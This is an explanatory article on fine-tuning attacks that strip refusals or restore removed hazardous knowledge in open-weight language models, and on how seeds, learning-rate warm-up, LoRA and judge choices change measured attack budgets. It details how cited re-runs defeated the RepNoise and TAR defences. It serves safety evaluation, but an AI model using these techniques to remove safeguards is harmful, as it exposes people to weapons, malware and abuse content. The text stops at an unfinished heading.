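# How Training Settings and Random Seeds Change Fine-Tuning Attack Budgets in AI Safety Evaluations

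## Fine-tuning attacks and the budgets used to measure them

A large language model is a program that produces text, and its output depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights mainly during pretraining, a long stage of training on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general model to a particular job. Developers also use it for safety, by training the model on instructions paired with good answers and then rewarding it for responses that people prefer. Among other things, this teaches the model to refuse to help with fraud or malware.

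In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains a finished model a little more on examples of unwanted behaviour, so that it no longer refuses requests or changes in some other way. Safety evaluators run these attacks to find out how much it takes to flip a behaviour, which means pushing it past a threshold they fixed in advance while the model keeps its general ability. The attack budget consists of the training examples, training steps, compute and number of attempts they allow the simulated attacker. People most often quote the number of examples.

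### How fine-tuning changes behaviour

Each example for a chat model pairs a prompt with a response, and training raises the probability of that response given that prompt. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change Δθ to the starting weights θ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is the standing instruction given to the model, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the response the trainer wants. The formula is the same whether aᵢ is a recipe, a refusal or working malware.

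The change extends well beyond the training examples. Qi and colleagues tested their models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, none of which appeared in the training data, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers given the most harmful score. Even one pass over Alpaca, a common set of ordinary, harmless instructions, raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

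Fine-tuning attacks usually target refusal, but evaluators could apply the same method to other behaviors. For example, they could measure how many training examples it takes to make a candid model flatter its users or a cautious model take risks.

Developers have practical reasons to attack their own models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further out of the developer's sight, and some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*, a benchmark of such attacks, that tests on the original model alone may give too favourable a picture of its safeguards. Researchers who build defences also need to measure how well safeguards withstand these attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard tamper-resistant if a safety score stays high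 after a broad range of strong attacks on the weights. They limit the attacker's compute, for example to 500 training steps. Some limit is necessary because an attacker with enough compute could train a model from scratch without safeguards.

### Capability, propensity and what a small count suggests

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A model that could write malware but declines has the capability without the propensity. A fine-tuning attack on refusals aims to change the propensity without changing the capability.

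Compliance with harmful requests and general capability need separate tests, because an attack can make a model fully compliant but no longer capable. Hossain and colleagues therefore measure compliance on one benchmark and general knowledge on another. Tamirisa and colleagues note a similar problem for defenses, since overwriting the weights with noise would make a model highly tamper-resistant but useless. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest attacks brought models close to the maximum compliance score. Their test graded how specific and convincing an answer was but didn't check whether it was correct, so it left open how much harm these models could do.

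The distinction also explains why people draw conclusions from the number of examples an attack needs. Ten examples cannot contain the knowledge needed to answer hundreds of unrelated harmful requests. If a model answers them after training on ten, it must already have had most of that knowledge, and the training changed only whether the model used it. If so few examples can change a model's disposition to refuse, that disposition looks shallow. Qi and colleagues suggested from their own results that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the amounts of data and found that 100 question-and-answer pairs undid safety training that had used about 100,000.

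Flipping a disposition with ten examples proves that ten examples can be enough, but a large count is weaker evidence that a disposition is firmly held. If a thousand examples fail to flip it, the disposition may be robust, or the evaluator's training may have been too gentle, too short, or based on poor examples. Much of the difficulty in these measurements comes from telling these cases apart.

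### Steps, epochs and examples seen

In each training *step*, the software runs a *batch* of examples through the model, measures the error, and updates the weights once. An *epoch* is one full pass over the dataset. The *learning rate* sets how strongly each step adjusts the weights. For example, a rate of 0.3 adjusts them three times as strongly as a rate of 0.1 (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*). The *optimizer* is the rule that turns the measured error into a specific change for each weight. AdamW, a common choice, uses the recent history of each weight's gradients (which show how changing the weight would affect the error).

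Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the *LoRA adapter*, an alternative that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. The adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. For all of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

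A *seed* is the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the data and the starting values of an adapter. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different models.

The batch size reported in a paper may not be the number of examples used for each update. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, gives the *effective batch size* as the batch size on each device, times the number of devices, times the number of gradient accumulation steps. Gradient accumulation means adding up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights, usually because one large batch would not fit in memory. In the example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* guide, a batch size of 8 with 4 accumulation steps gives an effective batch size of 32.

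These quantities obey a simple identity:

steps = epochs × distinct examples ÷ effective batch size

*Distinct examples* are the different items in the dataset, however often training repeats them. *Examples seen* are steps multiplied by effective batch size, which counts every repeat. For example, each attack in *TamperBench* uses 1,350 distinct examples in batches of 16. On a single device without gradient accumulation, one pass over the data takes 1,350 ÷ 16, or about 84 steps. The longest runs last 1,024 steps, which makes 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 examples seen, or about 12 passes.

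The benchmark's settings also list the number of epochs as 1, but according to Hugging Face, a limit on steps overrides this setting, and training repeats the data until it reaches the limit. The shortest runs stop after 16 steps, when the model has seen 256 examples and most of the dataset is still unused. A reader told only that the attack "used 1,350 examples" could not tell the shortest runs from the longest, which process 64 times as much data.

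### Where the small headline counts came from

The best-known example counts come from October 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. Ten examples raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and that of Llama from 0.3% to 50.0%. Llama's rate was higher with more data, at 80.3% with 50 examples and 80.0% with 100, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's changed little. The Llama run on ten examples used a batch size of ten, so the attack took five training steps.

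In the same month, Yang and colleagues reported that 100 examples and one hour on a single GPU were enough to subvert eight models from five organisations. They tested refusals on categories of request left out of the training data and also checked the models' general abilities.

The two papers are often cited together as evidence that a handful of examples suffices. Their training settings had little in common:

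| Attack | Distinct examples | Batch size | Epochs | Steps | Examples seen | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.00005 |
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 500 | 0.00005 |
| Yang and colleagues, 7-billion-weight models | 100 | 128 | 25 | 25 | 2,500 | 0.00001 |
| Yang and colleagues, 13-billion-weight models | 100 | 128 | 15 | 15 | 1,500 | 0.00001 |

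The step counts for Yang and colleagues are based on the assumption that each pass was a single batch, since 100 examples do not fill a batch of 128. On that assumption, their attack on the smaller models used ten times as many distinct examples as the smallest Llama attack, took five times as many steps, and processed fifty times as many examples in total, counting repeats. Its learning rate was one fifth as high. How much bigger one attack was than the other therefore depends on which measure is used.

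A small number of harmful examples can still remove refusals in newer models. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that as few as 10 could almost entirely remove refusal. The result came from a grid of training settings on two open-weight models of about 8 billion weights. Those 10 were part of a dataset of about 5,000 distinct examples, nearly all harmless, whereas Qi and colleagues' 10 were the entire dataset. Both results support the view that refusals are easy to remove, but the two figures measure different things.

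### What the count belongs to

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues shows the trouble with treating such a count as a property of the model. They wrote ten examples with no overtly harmful content, designed to give the model a new and more obedient identity, and trained on them for different numbers of epochs. The harmfulness rates were:

| Model | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
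| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

Every cell uses ten distinct examples. If an evaluator counts a rate of 50% or more as a flip, GPT-3.5 Turbo resists ten examples at three epochs, barely resists them at five, and flips by a wide margin at ten. The ranking of the two models also depends on the number of epochs, since GPT-3.5 Turbo looks much more resistant than the other model after three epochs but less resistant after ten. The training was not otherwise identical, because OpenAI's service let the researchers choose only the number of epochs.

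Some results are less sensitive to training settings. When Qi and colleagues varied the number of epochs in their attack with 100 harmful examples, its success hardly changed, probably because 100 examples were already far more than the attack needed. Settings matter most near the smallest number of examples that works, which is the number an evaluator wants to report.

Evaluators who leave the settings alone still face this problem, because the software applies its defaults. In Hugging Face's library, these are a batch size of 8 per device, three epochs, a learning rate of 0.00005 that declines over the run, and a seed of 42. With ten examples on one device, they produce six training steps, a number that was not chosen to test how well a model's behaviour withstands fine-tuning.

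Attack results can also vary by chance, but Qi and colleagues' main tables give only one rate per setting, with no spread across seeds. The order of the data could hardly have affected their smallest Llama attack, since every batch held all ten examples, but a different draw of ten from the same source might have given a different rate. The seed can affect results more when the dataset is larger or when an adapter starts from random values.

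The measured budget also depends on how widely the evaluator searches. One successful run shows that ten examples can be enough, but a failed run rules out only one configuration (a complete choice of training settings) with one seed. As the evaluator tries more configurations and seeds, the smallest number of examples found to work can only fall or stay the same. Two careful teams could therefore publish different counts for identical weights because one tried a single configuration and the other tried forty. The claim that a model flips at ten examples is incomplete without the configuration, the seeds and the size of the search that produced that count.

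## Two published defences that failed when the attack was re-run

In 2024 two research teams published methods meant to keep an open-weight model's safeguards in place after an attacker fine-tunes it. Each team attacked its own models with hundreds or thousands of training steps and reported that the safeguards mostly held. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) repeated some of those attacks on the same models. Attacks that had failed now succeeded after changes as small as reordering the training data.

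### What RepNoise claimed

As a model processes text, each layer passes a set of numbers to the next. These numbers are the model's internal representation of the text. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves the representations of harmful text largely intact, so a little fine-tuning is enough to bring the harmful behaviour back. Their method, RepNoise, tries to turn those representations into random noise before the developer releases the model. It trains the model to minimise

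L = L(harmless) + α · L(noise) − β · L(harmful)

L(harmless) is the prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low keeps the model useful. L(noise) measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. L(harmful) is the prediction error on harmful answers, and training raises it because the term has a minus sign. The constants α and β set the weight of the last two terms.

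Rosati and colleagues count an attack as successful when a harmfulness score passes a threshold chosen by the defender, and they say a defence works if reaching that threshold takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. They attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.00006 and 0.00008. One pass through the data in batches of four takes 250 or 2,500 steps. A classifier scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The attack raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the model defended with RepNoise stayed between 0.08 and 0.13.

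### What TAR claimed

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, trains a model against simulated attackers. They built one version to protect refusals, but their main aim was to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the attacker here is trying to restore a capability.

TAR first pushes the representations of hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does. The second stage repeats a cycle 750 times. Each cycle fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures the model's uncertainty about such text at points along the way. It then restores the pre-attack weights and adjusts them so that the same attack would leave the model more uncertain. Another loss term keeps the model's behaviour on other text close to normal.

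The main test was the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge related to weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

The size of the claim depends on the version of the paper. In the original, Tamirisa and colleagues tested up to 28 "adversaries", most of which were the same kind of fine-tuning with different settings. The attacks ran for 1,000 steps by default, and some ran for 5,000. Average accuracy on the biology questions was 31.3% after the attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The revised paper lists 26 adversaries for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, all running for 500 steps. Its biology average is 35.2%. Qi and colleagues were responding to the original claim.

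### The same attacks with different seeds

For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used the released model with the original code, data, training settings and classifier. They changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled differently for each run. The original code had no randomness, because it kept the data in a fixed order and always chose the model's most likely next word when generating answers. Rosati and colleagues had reported a significance test with p below 0.001, but a test on runs without randomness cannot show how much the result varies between training runs.

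Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as the undefended model. When they turned shuffling off again, they reproduced the published scores, which fell within the range of the shuffled runs. The original measurements were correct but covered only one ordering of the data.

Extra attempts take little compute in this case. Five runs on 1,000 examples take 1,250 steps in total, half as many as the single run on 10,000 examples that the defence had appeared to withstand.

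For TAR, Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attack configurations five times each, with 1,000 steps per run. The model scored near 25% on the biology questions before the attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the re-run, the best of the five runs passed 60% for each attack, not far below the model's score of about 71% before TAR. The reported figures again lay within the range of the five runs.

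The TAR code was supposed to shuffle the data, but Qi and colleagues found that the data-loading software could replace the random order with a fixed one or override the user's seed with a default. They avoided this by shuffling the dataset before passing it to that software. Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed the seed problem and found that their original tests had used only data orders TAR had already been trained against.

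### Different code for the same attack

Qi and colleagues also rewrote the attacks using a standard Hugging Face trainer, which is widely used and debugged. With nominally the same settings, the rewritten attack did as much damage to the RepNoise model as to the undefended model, and its results were more consistent than the original code's. Attacks on TAR also became more stable and generally more successful.

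A bug in the original training code is one likely reason for the difference on RepNoise. Software often pads short examples with filler to make all the examples in a batch the same length, and a trainer should ignore this filler when it measures the model's error. The original code counted both the filler and the attacker's questions, so part of each update went into predicting text the attacker had no use for. The new code measured error on the answers alone. It also sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely word, so the trainer was not quite the only difference between the two tests.

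Another fault was that about 75% of the items in the RepNoise test set also appeared in the data used to build the defence and to attack it. This overlap could have helped either the defence or the attack. Qi and colleagues therefore built an attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions with no overlap between them, and re-ran their own version of the attack. They found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

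### Warm-up and the gradient spike

The next changes were to the training settings. *Warm-up* means starting with a very low learning rate and gradually raising it to its full value. *Cosine decay* then lowers it along a smooth curve for the rest of the run. The table lists the attacks on TAR, all of which used AdamW for 1,000 steps with a full learning rate of 0.00002. TAR was meant to make the model forget the biology text in the "forget" data without affecting its knowledge of the biology text in the "retain" data.

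| Attack on TAR | Data | Batch size | Learning-rate schedule | Weights trained | Compute (10¹⁷ operations) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | Forget | 32 | Constant | All | 4.4 | Reported as a failure; best re-run above 60% |
| Original 2 | Forget | 64 | Constant | All | 8.9 | Reported at about 45%; best re-run above 60% |
| Original 3 | Forget | 64 | 30 warm-up steps, then constant | All | 8.8 | Reported as a failure; best re-run above 60% |
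| Original 4 | Forget | 64 | Constant | LoRA adapter | 7.1 | Reported as largely successful; re-run agreed |
| New 1 | Forget | 64 | 100 warm-up steps, then cosine decay | All | 8.8 | Consistently successful |
| New 2 | Retain | 64 | 100 warm-up steps, then cosine decay | All | 25 | Largely successful |

Original 3 and New 1 differ only in their schedules. With the original code, Original 3 gave very different results from seed to seed and sometimes failed, while New 1 restored most of the lost accuracy every time. Both used the same 6,046 distinct examples, number of steps and compute, so an attack budget reported in any of those units would be the same for the unreliable attack and the reliable one.

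Qi and colleagues found the weakness by plotting the first steps of training. When they attacked the TAR model with the original schedules, the gradients were extremely large at the start and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes in the weights, which damaged the model. A damaged model does badly on the biology questions whether or not the knowledge is still recoverable from its original weights. This account fits the results of Tamirisa and colleagues, who note that when TAR kept accuracy on hazardous topics low after an attack, accuracy on other topics was low too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, but an attacker with better settings may be able to solve it.

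Warm-up helps because the weights barely move while the gradients are at their most extreme. Without it, the learning rates of the first ten steps add up to ten times the full rate. The sum is less than twice the full rate with 30 warm-up steps, and about half the full rate with 100. With 100 steps, the early spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

Some details remain uncertain. AdamW rescales gradients, so a very large gradient does not produce an equally large update. Qi and colleagues also introduced the longer warm-up and the cosine decay together, without testing each alone. The decay begins only after the 100 warm-up steps, so it can't explain why the early spike went away, but it may have made the later part of the run more reliable.

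TAR's own training may explain this gap. According to the revised paper, all six simulated attackers in the biology version used AdamW with no warm-up and trained every weight rather than a LoRA adapter. Original 4 is the same attack as Original 2 but with a LoRA adapter instead of full fine-tuning, and it largely broke the safeguard with about a fifth less compute.

### What the low scores measured

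TAR's first public model had a problem that showed up without any fine-tuning. It scored close to 25% on the standard test, which gives the model a bare question and checks which of the letters A to D it considers the likeliest next token. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions into Llama 3's normal chat format. The model now tended to answer in sentences, so they had GPT-4o and human readers identify its choices, and accuracy was consistently above 45%. Adding only the marker that normally opens a text raised the standard test score from 24.0% to 39.8%. If an evaluator had counted 40% as a flip, this model would have needed no training examples in the chat format and an unknown number on the standard test.

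On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in their public code repository, *tamper-resistance*, that some of the training data had been contaminated, and released a new model. The data meant to preserve ordinary abilities had contained a good deal of the biology that TAR was supposed to remove. The new model scored between 24% and 28% on the standard test in every question format Qi and colleagues used. The re-runs above used this new model, so the weaknesses to new seeds and longer warm-up remained after the repair.

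The repaired model was also much less useful. Asked "What is microbiology?", it produced gibberish, which makes its near-random score on hazardous biology less impressive. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.4% before TAR to 4.8%, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with 18.8% of a set of harmful requests, up from 4.3%.

Qi and colleagues argue that neither method had removed the information it targeted. Their New 2 attack trained the TAR model only on the retain data, which should not have taught it the forgotten material, yet the model regained most of its accuracy on the hazardous questions. The RepNoise model largely returned to answering harmful questions after training on 100 examples with no harmful content, whether those examples gave it an obedient new identity or were ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

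According to the published figures, RepNoise withstood fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples but failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. The two smaller attacks went through their data 25 times instead of once and used less than half the compute of the 10,000-example attack. Their learning rates, 0.00002 and 0.00005, were no higher than those Rosati and colleagues had tested. However, Rosati and colleagues claimed protection only against training data similar to the harmful data used to build the defence, so their claim does not cover these two attacks, but it does cover the re-runs with new seeds.

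### The case for the defenders

Qi and colleagues chose these two defences partly because both papers described what the attacker can do (the threat model) and where the defences failed. Rosati and colleagues, for instance, acknowledged that a high enough learning rate would defeat RepNoise. Such limited claims can still be useful, and Qi and colleagues compare them to a rating which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They also accept that the two methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and they found that TAR made some attack configurations less effective.

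Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that LoRA attacks got past TAR, but their headline average gave this little weight because only 2 of the 28 adversaries used LoRA. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be about 28%, which looks like a nearly complete success, but a real attacker would use one of the two that worked. Another 18 of the 28 were variations on full fine-tuning with a single biology dataset, so the average counted much the same attack repeatedly. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result across seeds and configurations.

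After correcting the seed problem, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with different data orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run and then varied. They cut the standard test to 500 steps and averaged three seeds for each attack. The narrower claim of resistance over 500 steps is better supported, and Qi and colleagues' 1,000-step results don't directly contradict it. But a high average loss over three runs can still include a run in which the attack succeeds. The revised list of biology attacks also has no warm-up longer than 30 steps, so it leaves out the schedule that had worked most reliably against TAR.

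Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion about TAR in an MIT graduate thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Zhang tested TAR against full fine-tuning and against methods that save compute by training fewer weights. Models with TAR were harder to attack than models with no safeguard, but the same attack succeeded from some starting points and failed from others. Zhang considers this a critical security risk because an attacker needs only one success.

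## Defining the behaviour, the threshold and the permitted attacker

Qi and colleagues could re-test RepNoise and TAR because both papers defined the attacker and the measure of success. An evaluator who defines these after seeing the results can get several different counts from the same runs, so the definitions have to come before any training.

### The flip count

The flip count F is the smallest number of distinct examples at which a stated attack flips the behaviour in a stated share of runs:

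F = min { N : for some c in C, at least a share q of seeds give B > τ and D ≤ u }

Here N is the number of distinct examples. C is the set of configurations the evaluator will try, and c is one of them. B is the trained model's score for the unwanted behaviour, and τ is the threshold that score must pass. D is the model's loss of general ability, and u is the utility limit, the largest loss allowed.

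Because one configuration is enough, the most effective attack in the set determines the count. Pooling the runs from all configurations would give the same count or a higher one, since the weak configurations would lower the share of successes.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which Rosati and co-authors wrote shortly before the RepNoise paper, contains the closest forerunner of this definition. Its "weak resistance" is the step-based test that the RepNoise paper also used, and "strong resistance" means that no amount of training takes the model past the harmfulness threshold. Neither accounts for seeds. The framework's condition on general ability, called stability, applies to the defended model before the attack, whereas the limit u applies to the model after the attack.

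### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tries one configuration with five seeds at four dataset sizes, and every run stays within the utility limit. The scores in this table are invented.

| Distinct examples | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Runs above 0.5 | Runs above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 4 | 1 |
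| 40 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 5 | 4 |
| 80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |

If four of the five seeds must succeed (q = 80%), the flip count is 20 with a threshold of 0.5 and 40 with a threshold of 0.7. The required share matters as much. Requiring only one success in five lowers the count at the 0.5 threshold to 10, and requiring all five raises the count at the 0.7 threshold to 80. With four successes required, the count at the 0.7 threshold would also have risen to 80 if one of the four successful runs at 40 examples had broken the utility limit.

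The exact doubling is partly due to the sizes tested. Assuming that more data never makes the attack weaker, the evaluator knows only that the first count is between 11 and 20 and the second between 21 and 40. If no size had worked, the result would have been "more than 80".

### Where to put the threshold

An average harmfulness score of 0.5 can mean that half the answers are fully harmful and the rest harmless, or that every answer is half harmful. The share of answers with the top score avoids this ambiguity but ignores partly harmful answers.

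Models also differ in how much they comply before any attack. Hossain and colleagues measured compliance using StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a grading method that scores each answer from 0 to 1. Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 0.64 before any attack, so with a threshold of 0.5 its flip count is zero. That fairly describes a model that rarely refuses, but it doesn't show how resistant its few refusals are to attack. An evaluator who wants to measure that resistance needs a threshold relative to the starting score.

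*Immunization* offers two rules for setting the threshold. The strict rule sets it at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. The lenient rule requires only that the defended model, once attacked, be less harmful than a successfully attacked undefended model, and *Immunization* questions whether passing it should count as a defence. In the published RepNoise results, the attacks left the defended model slightly above the original model's starting score and far below the attacked undefended model, so every attack succeeded by the strict rule and none did by the lenient one. A threshold set at the starting score will also pick up measurement noise, so most evaluators will want a threshold between the two and a reason for choosing it.

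### The utility limit

A search that only maximises harmfulness will sometimes select a model that has lost much of its general ability. Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B that full fine-tuning produced, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had fallen from 59% to 18%. The questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%.

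They therefore accept an attack only if the MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than a tenth of its starting value. For Qwen3-8B, this means staying above about 53%. Loosening the limit to a fifth made the worst accepted models more harmful, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The limit is also hard to apply precisely, because they used 560 questions, which gives a 95% margin of about 4 points around a score of 59%, and the permitted fall is only 6 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error in the difference, but chance can still determine whether a borderline attack is accepted.

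Another problem is that some defended models have already lost ability before the attack. The public TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against roughly 45% for the undefended model. (It failed to give the letter of an option in 22% of its answers, and a grader that read the full answers put its score at 24%.) If the evaluator measures the loss from TAR's own starting point, an attack can succeed by producing a nearly useless model. If the evaluator measures it from the undefended model, an attack can succeed only if it repairs the damage done by the defence, so the defence gets credit for that damage. The stability condition helps by requiring the evaluator to check the defended model first and reject the defence if the model has lost too much ability.

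One general test may also miss the ability that matters. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding did too in 79% to 89% of cases, but scores on a test of biology research skills did not move with them. Hossain and colleagues also accept that some successful attacks may not need to preserve ability. Someone who wants abusive messages does not need a model that can answer graduate-level science questions, so a limit based on MMLU-Pro would exclude attacks that suit this person.

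### Refusals and poor answers

Even within the utility limit, a low harmfulness score can come from poor answers rather than refusals. One version of StrongREJECT uses a language model to judge whether an answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is, then combines the three judgements. Across the malicious attacks in *TamperBench*, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored an average of 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base an average of 0.84. With a threshold of 0.8, the small model would appear to have resisted, even though it refused only 12% of the time, compared with 10% for the large one. Most of the gap in scores came from the small model's vaguer and less convincing answers.

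The same breakdown can count in a defence's favour. After malicious attacks, the public TAR model still refused 38% of requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. Lost abilities therefore do not fully explain the TAR model's lower harmfulness score.

Reading a few answers is a quick way to check all this. Hossain and colleagues sorted ten answers from each of several models by hand. Before any attack, the post-trained Qwen3-4B had refused five requests and given incoherent replies to the other five, but a judge that scores only harm would not distinguish the refusals from the incoherent replies.

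The opposite error also occurs, when a harmless answer is counted as compliance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on ordinary instructions and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. One request was for insults to use at a family dinner. A Llama model replied with a mild remark about the economy. The judge marked the request as fulfilled, though a separate tool scored the reply's toxicity at only 0.04 out of 1.

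The refusal rate is the better behaviour score for claims about disposition because it comes closest to measuring what the model is inclined to do. Claims about danger also require a measure of the quality of the model's answers.

### The judge

Most evaluators leave the grading to a judge, usually another language model with written instructions. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), five judge models graded the same 330 answers with the same instructions, and their average scores ranged from 3.17 to 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hossain and colleagues compared two judges for StrongREJECT, the full grading method and a small model trained to imitate it. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 with the full method and 0.62 with the small model, so it would exceed a threshold of 0.7 only with the full method.

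The wording of a judge model's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade one set of answers with 12 versions of the instructions, all using the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, with six versions above 25% and six below. The safest and least safe of the six models tested kept their places, but those in the middle changed order. Copyright requests caused most of the disagreement, with a swing of 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. The wording may therefore affect evaluations of weapons or cybercrime refusals less than the overall range suggests. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was right.

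*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) is more reassuring. Two judges from different companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 answers, and a human annotator mostly agreed with the main judge on a smaller sample. One judge marked 21 answers as unsafe and the other marked 19. These figures imply that the judges disagreed on 12 answers and that both flagged only 14 of the 26 that either one flagged. A flip depends only on the total, so the similar totals are good news for the method even though the judges often flagged different answers. However, nearly all of the 250 answers were safe, and two judges could disagree much more often about a fine-tuned model that complies about half the time.

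Some judges also score empty answers as harmful. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench gave an average score of 0.961 out of 1 to answers that promised a step-by-step guide and then stopped, although its instructions told it to treat them as harmless. This could matter a great deal at small budgets if a model learns to agree to a harmful request before it learns to provide the content. Under StrongREJECT's instructions, irrelevant or non-specific answers count as refusals.

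An evaluator should therefore use the same judge and instructions for every model in a comparison. A threshold from another team's paper is of little use without that team's judge.

### Temperature and the number of test prompts

A language model picks each token from a range of possibilities, and the *temperature* controls how random that choice is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token. Fraser and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models at 0 and at 0.7. The higher temperature always raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models but made no clear difference to the Mistral models. At 0.7, scores also varied between repeated tests of the same model, usually more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One model received the same hateful request twice and scolded the user the first time but wrote the abuse the second time.

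Testing at zero temperature makes a result easy to repeat, but it covers only one answer per prompt, and a user who gets a refusal can ask again. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at all the settings a user could choose. For a flip count, this means fixing the temperature in advance and, if it is above zero, scoring each model several times.

The number of prompts limits how precisely an evaluator can compare a model's rate of harmful answers with the threshold. If half of the answers are harmful, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 prompts and 5 with 440. A model whose true rate equals the threshold will measure above it about half the time, and testing many dataset sizes gives it many chances to do so. One remedy is to call a flip only when the lower end of the margin is above the threshold. With 440 prompts and a 50% threshold, this requires an observed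 rate of about 55%. Adding prompts does not correct for a judge that is too strict or too lenient.

### First crossing or lasting change

Harmfulness doesn't always rise steadily during training. When Fraser and colleagues trained a Llama model on its own answers to ordinary questions, it became safer after one epoch but ended slightly less safe than it began. In their main experiments, which used answers written by others, harmfulness rose or stayed level after the first epoch. Earlier results conflict. In the 2023 experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs of training on harmless data, but other researchers found that it generally rose.

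Suppose a run on 20 examples scores 0.30, 0.56, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.44 after successive epochs. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flips under a "first crossing" rule but not under a "stays crossed" rule, so the same run can support a count of 20 or rule it out. Rosati and colleagues use a first-crossing rule to test RepNoise. This rule suits an attacker who can save the model after every epoch and keep the worst copy. A stays-crossed rule is better for studying where an ordinary customer's model ends up. An evaluator who tests every saved copy should also count each one as an attempt, because each is another chance to cross the threshold.

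### What the attacker may do
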